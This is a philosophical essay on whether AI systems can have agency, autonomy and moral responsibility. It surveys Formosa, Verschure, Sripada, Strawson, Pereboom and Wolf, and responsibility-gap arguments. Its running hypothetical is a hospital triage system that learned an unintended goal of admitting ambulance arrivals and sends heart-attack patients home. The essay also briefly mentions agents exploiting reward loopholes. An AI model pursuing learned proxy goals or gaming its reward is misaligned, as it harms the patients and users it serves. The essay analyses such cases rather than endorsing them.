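Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They use three criteria proposed by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders: interacting with the environment, acting without constant outside direction, and changing behaviour through experience. A bacterium meets all three as it moves toward food and away from harm. Formosa et al. argue that AI systems do not, because they pursue objectives that people set in advance and cannot adapt beyond their training.

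The claim about adaptation is too strong for current agents. A language-model agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries another approach is adapting to its environment, even though its weights stay the same. The claim about objectives would also exclude the bacterium, which did not choose survival as its goal. The bacterium does pursue its own survival, whereas the chest-pain system gains nothing when a patient recovers. But someone who works only for her children's benefit is still an agent.

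Their account of full autonomy is more convincing. It requires an agent to have values that are really its own, and the skills and attitudes needed to direct its life, such as critical reflection and self-respect. An autonomous agent sets and reorders its own goals, chooses from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and can revise the values that guide its choices. To show why the range matters, they borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can only decide whether to drink a drop of water now or later. The chest-pain system is similarly limited, since it can only wait, admit or discharge.

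Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because both have values that others imposed on them and that they cannot critically revise. The comparison supports denying AI systems full autonomy but counts against denying them basic agency, since oppressed people are plainly agents. Formosa and colleagues don't rule out that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness.

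Behind several of these denials is an argument that can be set out in three premises:

1. A being governs itself only if its ultimate goals are its own.
2. A goal that came from outside is not one's own.
3. An AI system's ultimate goals came from the people who built or operate it.

It follows that no AI system governs itself. But the second premise seems to imply that people don't govern themselves either. Evolution gave the doctor hunger and fear of pain, and parents and teachers taught her to care about the sick. She couldn't have chosen all of her values, because she would have needed some values to choose by. The critique of List appeals to the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. List rejects any requirement that people control everything that shaped their character, since nobody could meet it.

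A defender might narrow the premise to goals that someone deliberately instilled. Evolution had no plan for the doctor, whereas the designers had one for the system. But suppose her parents decided before she was born that she would be a doctor, and succeeded in raising her to become one. To judge whether medicine is now her own goal, we would still have to ask whether she has seriously considered other lives and could have left medicine, because her parents' plan doesn't answer either question.

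Continuing control is a stronger contrast between people and current AI systems. Developers can retrain a model or change its instructions at any time, while no parent has that power over an adult daughter. If the hospital could rewrite the doctor's values overnight, we would doubt that she governed herself, even on days when it left them alone. This difference is real, but it depends on who has access to the system, not on where its goals came from.

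Some systems form goals that nobody specified, which poses a difficulty for the third premise. Chai and Railton explain that this is much of the point of building AI agents. People supply the final goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. A driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. Similarly, the chest-pain planner might learn to keep one bed free in the afternoon because serious cases tend to arrive in the evening, even if its designers had never thought of doing so. But it would abandon this sub-goal as soon as keeping the bed free no longer improved the total reward. Such sub-goals are new, but they still serve an ultimate goal that the designers chose.

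The ambulance policy is a better counterexample, because nobody gave the system the aim of admitting whoever came by ambulance. On Dung's scale, developing goals that the designer did not intend counts toward a high level of autonomy. Yet this system does not seem to govern itself better than one that learned to look for heart attacks. It acquired its aim through an accident in its training data and has never considered whether that aim is good.

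Whether a goal is a being's own therefore depends on whether the being can examine its ultimate goals and change them as a result, not on whether someone else gave it the goal. A language model can write a criticism of the values its developers trained into it. But if its weights are frozen, the criticism doesn't change those values, and the developers decide what the next round of training will reward.

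Chai and Railton point out that the idea of agency does not require goals to come from outside. They suggest that natural agents revise their final goals because built-in behaviour takes less thought but copes badly when circumstances change. Designers who want flexible systems have the same reason to let those systems revise their goals. The hospital has a reason to object, because it bought the system to look after patients and the system might revise that goal.

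### Verschure's six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure has proposed both a list of what a self-governing system would need and a way to test for it. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, treats free will as a form of control that evolved because animals had to deal with others whose intentions they could not see. He calls it Responsible Autonomy. It comes in degrees, and he proposes that all six of its capacities are necessary:

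- Active decoupling: separating one's internal processes from immediate events, so as to simulate and evaluate things that are not present.
- Endogenous drive: having needs of one's own that give rise to goals.
- Leeway: generating alternative interpretations and actions from one's own causal model and history, rather than from current input or the statistics of the environment.
- Normative self-governance: inferring other people's states and norms, and letting them shape or hold back one's first impulses.
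- Diachronic integrity: keeping intentions, commitments and policies together over time despite disturbances.
- Experiential ownership: recognising which actions and outcomes are one's own doing, including actions one only considers.

The doctor's promise involves all of them. She imagines the patient alone at home that night. She wants things for herself, including an early end to her shift. She thinks of a bed on another ward that nobody has offered her. Because she knows what the patient expects, she resists the impulse to give his bed away, and she sticks to that decision through an evening of interruptions. She also knows that she made the promise and that she would be the one breaking it.

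Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, proposes a mechanism for these capacities and summarises it in one equation:

(Ξ, ξ*, a) = CESP(Ψ, u)

Ψ is the agent's state, which includes its needs, memories and causal model, and u is what it senses in the world and in its own body. CESP (compression, expansion, selection and projection) compresses what the agent has experienced, expands it into a set of possible courses of action (Ξ), selects one and checks it before committing to it (ξ*). The agent then takes action a. If the course fails a check, the process goes back to generating possibilities. If nothing passes in time, faster reactions and learned responses take over. An act is free to the degree that it is the committed result of the agent's own process. This degree is measured on six conditions, one for each capacity.

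Much of this resembles the chest-pain planner, which also compares possible futures before it acts. Verschure's model adds representations of other people's intentions and norms. It combines physical and social value on a common scale, as Sripada's theory does, but limits the weight of social demands so that they never cancel the agent's own needs. It also distinguishes holding back an action from choosing to do nothing. The doctor whose promise stops her from releasing the bed is holding back, whereas a colleague who decides that leaving things alone is best is choosing to do nothing.

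Endogenous drive is the capacity most likely to exclude artificial systems, because Verschure says it moves the agent by its own needs and "not by supplied reward". Standard RL systems fail that condition almost by definition. He can't be objecting to every outside source of needs, since in his model genes fix part of an animal's control system. An animal's needs seem to differ because they concern whether it stays alive, and its other goals grow out of them. A designer could build a robot that has to keep its battery charged, but the designer would still have supplied that need. Verschure still has to explain why a need supplied by evolution can count as the agent's own when one supplied by a designer can't.

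His tests, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), are meant to distinguish a capacity from an imitation of it. The starting assumption is that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. Researchers then intervene on the process that supposedly produces a capacity, and a particular internal quantity must change before the behaviour does. For each capacity, the tests specify a result that would refute the claim that the system has it.

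The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always follows a rule. The system might weigh the rule against other considerations, or it might have a filter that blocks certain outputs. Suppose the chest-pain system never sends home a patient who has been promised a bed. A researcher could reduce the internal weight of the promise. If the system weighs promises, it should then rate discharge more highly, and at some point its decision should change. The decision will stay the same if a filter at the end blocks the discharge. Someone who can only submit patient records cannot make this change, so under ESRA, whether the system has the capacity may remain undetermined.

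The same method could help test whether an agent meets Dung's requirement that it reflect on its reasons. A language-model agent can write a persuasive explanation of its choice, but the explanation may have played no part in the choice. If researchers altered the reasoning and the choice changed accordingly, that would be evidence that the reasoning influenced the choice.

Most of this work has yet to be done. Verschure describes his theory as a candidate, to be judged by the test it makes possible. He builds on an older theory of control that more than 370 studies have used or tested, but those studies don't establish that the six capacities are the right ones or that ESRA can detect them. Interventions also can't settle everything he claims. An experiment might show that a system lacks leeway, but not whether a being without leeway could still be responsible, because that depends on what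 responsibility requires.

According to Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement*, Verschure holds that no current AI system has achieved Responsible Autonomy. He applied his framework to two AI-related security incidents of 2026 and concluded that the systems fell short on at least three of the six capacities, all of which he proposes are necessary. He attributed the incidents to failures by the developers, not to AI systems with wills of their own. His conclusion is plausible because people still supply such systems' goals and can override them. But by his own standard, intervening on the processes that made a system act would give stronger evidence than a record of what it did in an incident.

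### Whether only living things can qualify

Verschure thinks engineers could in principle build a machine with all six capacities. Noble and Noble (2025) set a harder condition in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*. They argue that only biological agents can be responsible, because they have causal independence, intentions and creativity, and above all make use of chance. Organisms do this at every level, from the channels in cell membranes to anticipating what others will do. The immune system, for example, produces random mutations in some of its cells and keeps those that help against an infection. An organism's choices are therefore more like poker than chess, and unpredictable even in principle. Adding random numbers to an algorithm would not reproduce this.

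RL systems already use chance in a limited way when they explore, and poker programs randomise their bluffs so that opponents can't predict them. Noble and Noble can reply that these systems use chance at only one or two levels, whereas organisms use it at every level. They still need to explain why that matters for responsibility. The immune system uses chance and nobody holds it responsible, so using chance is not sufficient for responsibility. It isn't clear that unpredictability is necessary either, since the doctor is no less responsible for keeping her promise because the nurse can tell in the afternoon that she will keep it.

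Noble and Noble also accept that a machine that reproduced biology's use of chance across all its levels could become a responsible agent. Their position therefore depends on how organisms work, not on what they are made of. They add that building such a machine would erase the distinction between the living and the artificial.

### Agency relative to a frame

All these accounts assume that one can say whether a given system is an agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer always depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior decisions about how to describe the system. On their account, an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that observers could reasonably disagree about whether a system meets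 each of these conditions.

For example, one observer might draw a thermostat's boundary around the dial and sensor, while another might include the heater. Whether the thermostat causes the heating depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. An observer might say its goal is a comfortable room, but could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The thermostat adapts if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule that links temperature to output.

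The argument matters for the dispute about borrowed goals because the choice of boundary determines whether a system contains its goal. The model-based chest-pain system contains its goal if the boundary includes its reward function, but gets the goal from outside if the boundary includes only the part that plans. A language-model agent's instructions can likewise count as part of the agent or part of its surroundings. However, moving the boundary does not make a system any more able to examine its goal, so self-government depends less on the boundary than ownership does, if owning a goal only means containing it.

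Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes beyond what their examples show. Two frames can both be possible without being equally good. Treating a rock as trying to roll downhill, for example, adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. They acknowledge that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that Dennett's appeal to usefulness could become one. They also present their case as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work.

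The table applies the conditions to a thermostat, AlphaZero and a current language-model agent. Each system's boundary includes its software and tools but not the people who set its goals. Changes of approach during a task count as adaptation.

| Condition | Thermostat | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal by acting and adjusting to results | Only in a thin sense; it follows one fixed rule | Yes, within a game | Yes, within a task |
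| Searches ahead with a model (Butlin's acting for reasons) | No | Yes, over possible moves | Possibly, if its predictions guide its choices |
| Affects the physical world without human help (Dung's efficacy) | Yes, in one narrow way | No, only a game | Depends on its tools and supervision |
| Has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons (Dung's intentionality) | No | No sign of reflection | Disputed; it can write reasons that may not guide it |
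| Has intentional agency, alternatives and causal control (List) | Weak case; a mechanical explanation is enough | Strong case, within a game | Yes, according to Martela |
| Can critically revise its own values (Formosa and colleagues) | No | No; its designers fixed winning as the goal | No, according to Formosa and colleagues |
| Has all six capacities of Responsible Autonomy (Verschure) | No | No; its designers supplied the reward | No, according to Verschure |
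| Uses chance at every level, as organisms do (Noble and Noble) | No | No | No |

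## Whether a being whose aims were set for it can be blamed

A doctor deserves blame if she skips a blood test to leave on time and her patient dies. But suppose that reward learning produced her choice, and that her genes and upbringing had determined how much she valued a patient's safety relative to a free evening. Her goals would then be borrowed, much like a machine's. In a May 2026 talk at UMass Amherst's *First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, Chandra Sripada argued that a being with borrowed goals is not morally responsible for what it does, whether it is a machine or a person.

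### Sripada's argument

Imagine a version of the chest-pain system whose designers reward it only for beds that are empty in the morning. Patients' health counts for nothing. Applied to this system, Sripada's argument has five steps:

1. The designers fixed the reward function before the system learned anything. In an animal, biology does this. The function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.
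2. An agent acts knowingly if its values are accurate, and competently if it makes no mistakes. An agent that does both can choose only actions that serve its reward function.
3. The agent cannot revise its reward function by learning, because learning uses that function to tell whether a change is an improvement.
4. An agent with a bad reward function therefore cannot knowingly and competently do good instead, and cannot learn to.
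5. Such an agent is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada offers the last step of the argument as an intuition. The general conclusion, which he calls RL incompatibilism, is that reinforcement learners cannot be truly morally responsible for what they do.

The second step allows for some good deeds. The system might admit a patient by accident, or because it wrongly predicts that he will be gone by morning. It might also admit him deliberately, if it predicts that he will return for a ten-night stay if sent home tonight. But it cannot knowingly give him a bed when doing so leaves fewer beds empty in the long run.

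Sripada traces the third step to a general feature of machine learning. A program that learns to recognise faces adjusts its parameters to reduce some measure of error, and nothing in that process can show that it is the wrong measure.

The argument covers only knowing and competent action, so it leaves out lapses. The doctor may skip the test because she is tired and not thinking about what could happen, even though she cares far more about her patient than about her evening. She would then be failing to act on good aims. Sripada may have a separate argument for such cases, since he lists a manuscript called *It Is Impossible to Be Morally Responsible for Irrationality*.

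### Attempts to rescue the agent

Sripada argues that scale alone changes nothing. This answers critics who might say that the toy agent is too simple, since real reinforcement learners can deliberate, plan and control their impulses in a vast range of situations. With a better model of the hospital, for example, the empty-beds system would only find cleverer ways to empty beds.

Adding randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the system follows its recommendation with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. It will admit about one in ten of the patients it would have sent home. Some of them will be better off, but the system will have admitted them by chance, not because they were ill.

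Designers could also let the system choose among several reward functions. It would need a higher-order reward function to make that choice, and the designers would have to fix that one. If it favoured whichever function got the most beds emptied, the system would be no more able to care about patients.

A more ambitious proposal is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is. Sripada imagines an agent that starts by accepting deception when it serves its own interests. It asks, as Kant recommended, whether it could will this principle as a universal law, and gives the principle up when it finds that it could not. Sripada replies to the proposal that the designers might instead have told the agent to do whatever its selfish interests require. The selfish agent could reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, but would not be motivated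 to act on it.

This answer shows that moral reasoning cannot make every reinforcement learner responsible for what it does. But the answer does not apply to a morally motivated agent, which can knowingly do good and correct its mistakes about what is good. If that agent is not responsible either, it must be for some reason other than an inability to do good.

The last rescue attempt is an analogy between aims and beliefs. A Bayesian learner revises its initial probabilities as evidence comes in. Two people who disagree about how often a coin will land heads will agree after enough tosses, provided neither began by ruling out the true answer. Perhaps an RL agent's aims would also converge on the right ones, wherever they started.

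Sripada thinks this comparison matches up the wrong parts. A Bayesian's starting probabilities correspond to an RL agent's early value estimates, which experience corrects. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy for beliefs, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and it rains, her score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and lower is better. She can learn from the rain to forecast 0.9 next time, but not to want accurate forecasts if she was aiming at something else.

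Experiments have not settled whether people are reinforcement learners. If they are, the conclusion applies to them too. The doctor who knowingly and competently skipped the test would have been following a reward function that gave too much weight to her evening, and she would be no more to blame than the empty-beds system.

### Two older arguments for the same conclusion

Philosophers had already argued that nobody is responsible for anything. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, from the 1980s, starts from determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails every truth about later times.

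Let Np mean "p is true and nobody has any choice about it". The argument relies on the rule that if Np, and p logically guarantees q, then Nq. Let p describe the state of the world a million years ago together with the laws of nature. Nobody has any choice about that. If determinism is true, p guarantees that the doctor skips the test tonight, so nobody, including the doctor, has any choice about her skipping it. To conclude that she can't be blamed, one has to add that people are not responsible for what they have no choice about.

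Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, set out in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), doesn't depend on determinism. Strawson argues that when someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her values and preferences. To be truly responsible for the act, she must be truly responsible for being that way, so she must have chosen to be that way. But she could only have made that choice by relying on values she already had. To be responsible for those, she must have chosen them too, based on still earlier values, and so on without end. Nobody can complete such a series, so nobody is truly responsible.

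Strawson used "truly" to mean a kind of responsibility that would make sense of the idea that God could justly punish some people with eternal torment and reward others with eternal bliss. He didn't claim that such a God exists. He thought most people believe they have this kind of responsibility, and he reported that only two of the students he had discussed the argument with in fifteen years rejected it.

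Compatibilists hold that someone can be responsible even if determinism is true, as long as she acts from her own desires, free of threats, compulsions, hypnotic commands and the like. Strawson replied that this isn't true responsibility, and many compatibilists agree but see no reason to want anything more. He also considered Robert Kane's view that people make themselves through difficult choices whose outcome is partly undetermined. Strawson asked why the doctor isn't merely lucky when her better motives win, if chance decides whether they do. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand for self-creation, so it is a poor foundation for Strawson's argument.

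Sripada's argument avoids the commitments that made both older arguments controversial. It applies even in an undetermined world, doesn't refer to the distant past, and doesn't require people to have chosen the values that guide their choices. He relies instead on a reinforcement learner's specific inability to do good knowingly. But this makes his argument depend on facts about how the agent works. Strawson's argument would apply to any being that acts for reasons, whereas Sripada's fails for a person who isn't a reinforcement learner, or whose reward function can change in the way he denies.

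### Plum, Beth and the engineered robot

Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument also concerns people whose aims came from elsewhere. He first published it in 1995. It has four cases, in each of which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

- In Case 1, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly.
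- In Case 3, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In Case 4, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, and his genes and surroundings made him selfish.

In every case, Plum reasons about what to do, acts on a desire he endorses and would have responded to some reasons for sparing her. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and then argues that no difference between one case and the next affects responsibility. If so, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* explains why this threatens every form of compatibilism. If Plum lacks responsibility because his manipulators determine what he thinks and does, every action in a deterministic world has the same flaw.

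Philosophers who give a hard-line reply accept that Plum is responsible in every case, even Case 1. Those who give a soft-line reply look for a difference somewhere in the series. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation changes the process so much that the result is no longer an exercise of Plum's agency. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) says that Pereboom weakened his argument considerably in response to Demetriou's criticism, though Matheson thinks Pereboom didn't need to.

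The case in which a compatibilist first holds Plum responsible affects what she should think about machines. The chest-pain system most resembles Plum in Case 2, since its designers set its aims at the start and then left it to run. A designed system could be responsible if Plum becomes responsible in Case 2, once nobody is pressing the button, but not if he becomes responsible only in Case 3, where he has an ordinary human upbringing.

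In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä note that most critics of robot responsibility name some capacity that robots lack, such as emotion, and that roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assume for the sake of argument that robots have every capacity that responsibility is supposed to require, including consciousness and critical reflection on their own values. They argue that such robots may still not be responsible, because they acquired those capacities by design rather than through ordinary development.

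They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth values many things above philosophy, and has thought carefully about her way of life for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Although the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect and differ only in their histories, Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

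Unlike Beth, whose values the brainwashers overwrote, a new robot has no earlier values to overwrite. Hakli and Mäkelä answer this objection with another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates an agent with some values already in place. If the agent cannot shed those values, the values are compelled, even though the agent never had others. A robot may learn much that its makers did not foresee, but it needs some objective, such as a reward function, before it can learn anything. It cannot shed that objective, which undermines its responsibility for actions rooted in it.

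People also start life with motives they didn't choose and cannot easily shed, such as hunger and fear. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this objection and reply that the kind of cause matters, since engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. But they also accept that compulsion doesn't require an intelligent manipulator. Evolution could then have compelled some of the doctor's values, so the difference between her and the robot must be whether she can shed hers. In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) rejects their conclusion more broadly, arguing that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility.

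### Blaming people who did not choose their values

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, thought that sceptics misunderstood what blame is. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) he began with the feelings people have toward one another, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he slipped or did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he did it out of contempt. People also largely suspend resentment toward small children and people with severe mental illness, whom they try to look after or treat instead.

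*Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* explains Strawson's central argument in "Freedom and Resentment" that determinism cannot show that practices such as blame are unjustified. People make exceptions for those who are unusual in some way, but determinism, if true, is true of everything, so it gives no reason to count anyone as unusual.

If all human beings are reinforcement learners, that is an equally general fact. The patient's family would still resent the doctor for caring so little about him. Sripada can answer that he has identified a specific incapacity, and that people excuse small children because of their incapacities. But the incapacity in his argument is caring about the wrong things. His argument would excuse malicious people because they are malicious, and malice is what people resent. A sceptic may accept that result, but it needs more support than an intuition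 about a toy agent.

Strawson's account doesn't exclude a being from blame simply because someone designed it. The chest-pain system falls outside the account because it has no attitude toward the patient for anyone to resent. A machine that could show regard or contempt for people, understand their complaints and answer them would be a more serious candidate for blame.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a more detailed compatibilist theory in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that a person's responsibility for an action depends partly on how the mechanism that produced it, such as ordinary deliberation, would work in other circumstances. The mechanism must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, and in at least one situation it must respond to a sufficient reason to act otherwise. The person doesn't need to have been able to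 act otherwise in her actual situation.

The empty-beds system fails this test because it recognises no moral reasons, so Fischer and Ravizza could agree with Sripada that it isn't responsible. The system with a penalty of 0.25 for breaking a promise is harder to classify. When the penalty for using a bed is 0.50, admission scores 0.45, less than discharge, and the system breaks its promise to the patient. But if his chance of staying well at home fell from 0.90 to 0.65, discharge would score 0.40, and the system would keep its promise. If this counts as recognising a moral reason, the system is responsive to reasons even though its reward function never changes.

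Many human wrongdoers resemble this system more than the one that cares only about beds. The doctor who skipped the test cared about her patient, but too little; she would probably have run it if he had been grey and sweating. Sripada can still say that, with her reward function and in those exact circumstances, she could not have run the test knowingly and competently. Fischer and Ravizza deny that this matters, so the dispute is about whether responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise at the time or only a mechanism that would respond to stronger reasons.

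They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by coming to see that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of them. Children usually learn this from how their parents treat them. This view of herself must be suitably based on evidence, so a view implanted in her brain wouldn't count. By that standard, a developer could not make a language model responsible just by training it to write that it accepts the blame. The model would have to learn from experience that it is a fair target of blame, which the theory doesn't rule out.

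Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that even the most basic agents must acquire control over what they do by learning. In his example, a simple program defends a line against an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. The program doesn't know at first what the arrows mean, but it gets a reward when it blocks the attacker, and it gradually learns which move follows each arrow. As it learns, its designers hand over control of its behaviour. This is a reasonable account of how a policy can come to belong to a program, but it doesn't make the program's ultimate aim its own, because the designers decided to reward blocking the attacker. Räz also intends his account to cover agents that have no reasons or intentions, so it can't establish by itself that anyone should blame them.

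Susan Wolf described a harder case for compatibilists in 1987. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up at his father's side, takes him as a model, and comes to imprison, torture and kill people on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and he approves of his desires when he reflects on them, so he meets Frankfurt's conditions. Wolf nevertheless doubted that he is responsible.

Wolf reached the same verdict as Sripada about an agent with bad aims, but explained it differently. She thought JoJo is excused because his upbringing damaged his ability to recognise and appreciate the difference between right and wrong, and so to correct himself. The influence of other people and circumstances can't be the excuse, because it shapes everyone's values. The doctor's parents may have influenced her just as strongly, but they left her able to see why a patient's life matters more than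 her evening. Wolf had argued in 1980 that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if she could not have done otherwise. On that view, Sripada's morally motivated agent could deserve credit even though its designers gave it its aim.

Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story that begins much like JoJo's. A soldier's son adopts many of his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uncomfortable, reflects on what he has done, abandons most of his values and becomes a peace activist. They use the story to ask whether a robot could change like this. But since both men had tyrants for fathers, the story also suggests that the mercenary's ability to reflect and change makes him a better candidate for blame than JoJo. A robot with the same ability would satisfy Wolf no matter who built it. Hakli and Mäkelä would still object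 that the robot, unlike the mercenary, could never give up its deepest aim.

### Whether human rewards stay fixed

Sripada accepts that people come to care about new things for their own sake. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan was born disposed to enjoy company and athletic skill, and he watched the games with his father and friends until the team's victories became rewarding in themselves. Sripada calls this process reward attachment. When he says that biology fixes a person's reward function, he means that it fixes the basis on which the person forms such attachments.

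This qualification weakens the argument, as applied to people, more than he acknowledges. A fixed reward for empty beds prevents the system from knowingly giving up beds for a patient's sake, but a disposition to enjoy company and admire skill doesn't prevent anyone from becoming kind. The same disposition could attach one boy to a football team and another to a gang, and the second boy might later become attached to people the gang has hurt. Since his inborn disposition allows him to do good knowingly, the fourth step of the argument no longer follows. A sceptic can still object that the boy chose neither his disposition nor the people around him, but that is the Basic Argument, which Sripada wanted to do without.

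If some people were born with a basis that could attach only to cruelty, Sripada's argument would apply to them, and we would excuse them much as Wolf excuses JoJo. But the argument would then cover only exceptional people, and it would no longer show that nobody is responsible.

Sripada denies only that the agent can revise its reward function by learning what is worthwhile. Some other changes in what people find rewarding don't affect his argument. Puberty, for example, makes new things rewarding, but not because a teenager learns that her old rewards were mistaken.

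de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a theory on which people can do something close to that. He rejects the view that the ultimate rewards are inborn signals from things like food, sex and injury, because love and science would then be mere means to those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. He also rejects the view that people's acquired goals constitute their rewards. Acquiring a goal seems to involve learning, and learning needs a target that was there before the goal.

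He proposes that reward signals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. Just as the brain uses signals from the eyes to estimate how far away an object is, it takes the pleasure of eating a doughnut as evidence that eating it is worthwhile. Other evidence can correct that estimate. For example, someone who wants the doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Under certain conditions, including that the signals are not systematically misleading, the learner's estimates will converge on the true basic value.

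If he is right, the comparison with Bayesian learning is more useful than Sripada allowed, because evidence can correct even a person's sense of what is rewarding. The mercenary could stop trusting the thrill of battle, as he might stop trusting an optical illusion. But on this theory basic value itself never changes. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in motivating a person, and he doesn't claim that it is morally good. If the mercenary's basic value favoured killing, better evidence would only make him more devoted to killing. The theory therefore explains how people could correct bad aims that rest on mistaken estimates, but it doesn't answer Sripada's argument for anyone whose basic value is itself bad.

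### Systems that no longer carry their reward

To illustrate artificial agency, Sripada uses a language model that reasons through a puzzle before it answers. His second premise doesn't fit such a model very well, because a released model usually runs without its training reward and may never have represented that reward.

At the rural hospital, the system that learned to admit whoever came by ambulance sends home patients who are having heart attacks. It is making terrible mistakes by the standard of its training reward, but none by the standard of the rule it learned. It plainly isn't limited to serving its reward function, since it no longer serves it. Sripada could call it incompetent, but it would be odd to call it incompetent at something it isn't trying to do.

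He could repair the premise by replacing the reward function with whatever aims the system has after training. The designers and the training data would still have produced those aims, and a system with frozen weights could not change them by learning. But nobody could then infer from the reward function whether the system can do good knowingly, so someone would have to examine the system itself. Its aims may also vary with its instructions, so a language model that sends patients home under one set of instructions might admit them under another.

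*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns its moral obligations from a person's feedback instead of from an ethical theory programmed by its designers. The designers therefore control less of its moral education. But the agent also has to turn each obligation into a series of actions, and the reward function used in training shapes how it does so. A poorly designed reward function can lead the agent to exploit loopholes, so the paper suggests learning the reward from human feedback as well. A person would then correct both the agent's understanding of its obligations and how it acts on them, much as parents correct a child.

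A researcher could test whether such an agent can go against an aim it learned. She might train it to admit patients who come by ambulance, then show it a man who arrived by car with an alarming blood result, and explain why the result matters more than how he arrived. If the agent admitted him, and did the same for other patients when, and only when, the explanation applied to them, it would show the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require. If it could also tell good explanations from bad ones and use them to correct its aims, it would have much of the ability that JoJo lacks. Hakli and Mäkelä would still not blame it, because engineers gave it that ability.

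## Who answers for a machine built to act on its own

A man arrives at a rural hospital by car with an alarming blood result. The hospital's chest-pain system has learned to admit whoever comes by ambulance, so it sends him home, and he dies. If the system isn't an appropriate target for blame, his family will blame the people who built it and the hospital that installed it. The designers can reply that they rewarded the system for patients' health and never wrote a rule about ambulances. The hospital can reply that the system had done well elsewhere and that nobody on its staff could see how it reached its decisions.

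Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines would produce cases like this. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a machine that learns its own rules may have had neither.
3. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
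4. Some harms will therefore have nobody to blame, although blame seems fitting.

No one deserves blame for the man's death or for deaths in an earthquake, but blame seems fitting only for his, because a doctor who ignored his blood result would have deserved it. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

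Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong targets, and the officer who launched it did not control the choice. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that an army may fight only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

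That extra premise is more plausible in war than in medicine, because an army owes a special justification for killing people. If the premise applied to hospitals, they would have to reject a system that halved deaths from heart attacks whenever nobody was to blame for the remaining deaths.

John Danaher described a further problem in 2016, which he called the retribution gap. When someone suffers a serious wrong, people tend to want the wrongdoer punished as well as the victim compensated. A court can make an insurer pay the man's family, but it can't find someone who deserves punishment if no one does. Danaher thought this made the retribution gap much harder to close than a gap in legal liability. People might look for a scapegoat, such as the nurse who happened to be supervising the system that night. Danaher did not assume that the desire for retribution is good, and he noted that frustrating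 it could help those who want a less retributive criminal law.

### Releasing something unpredictable

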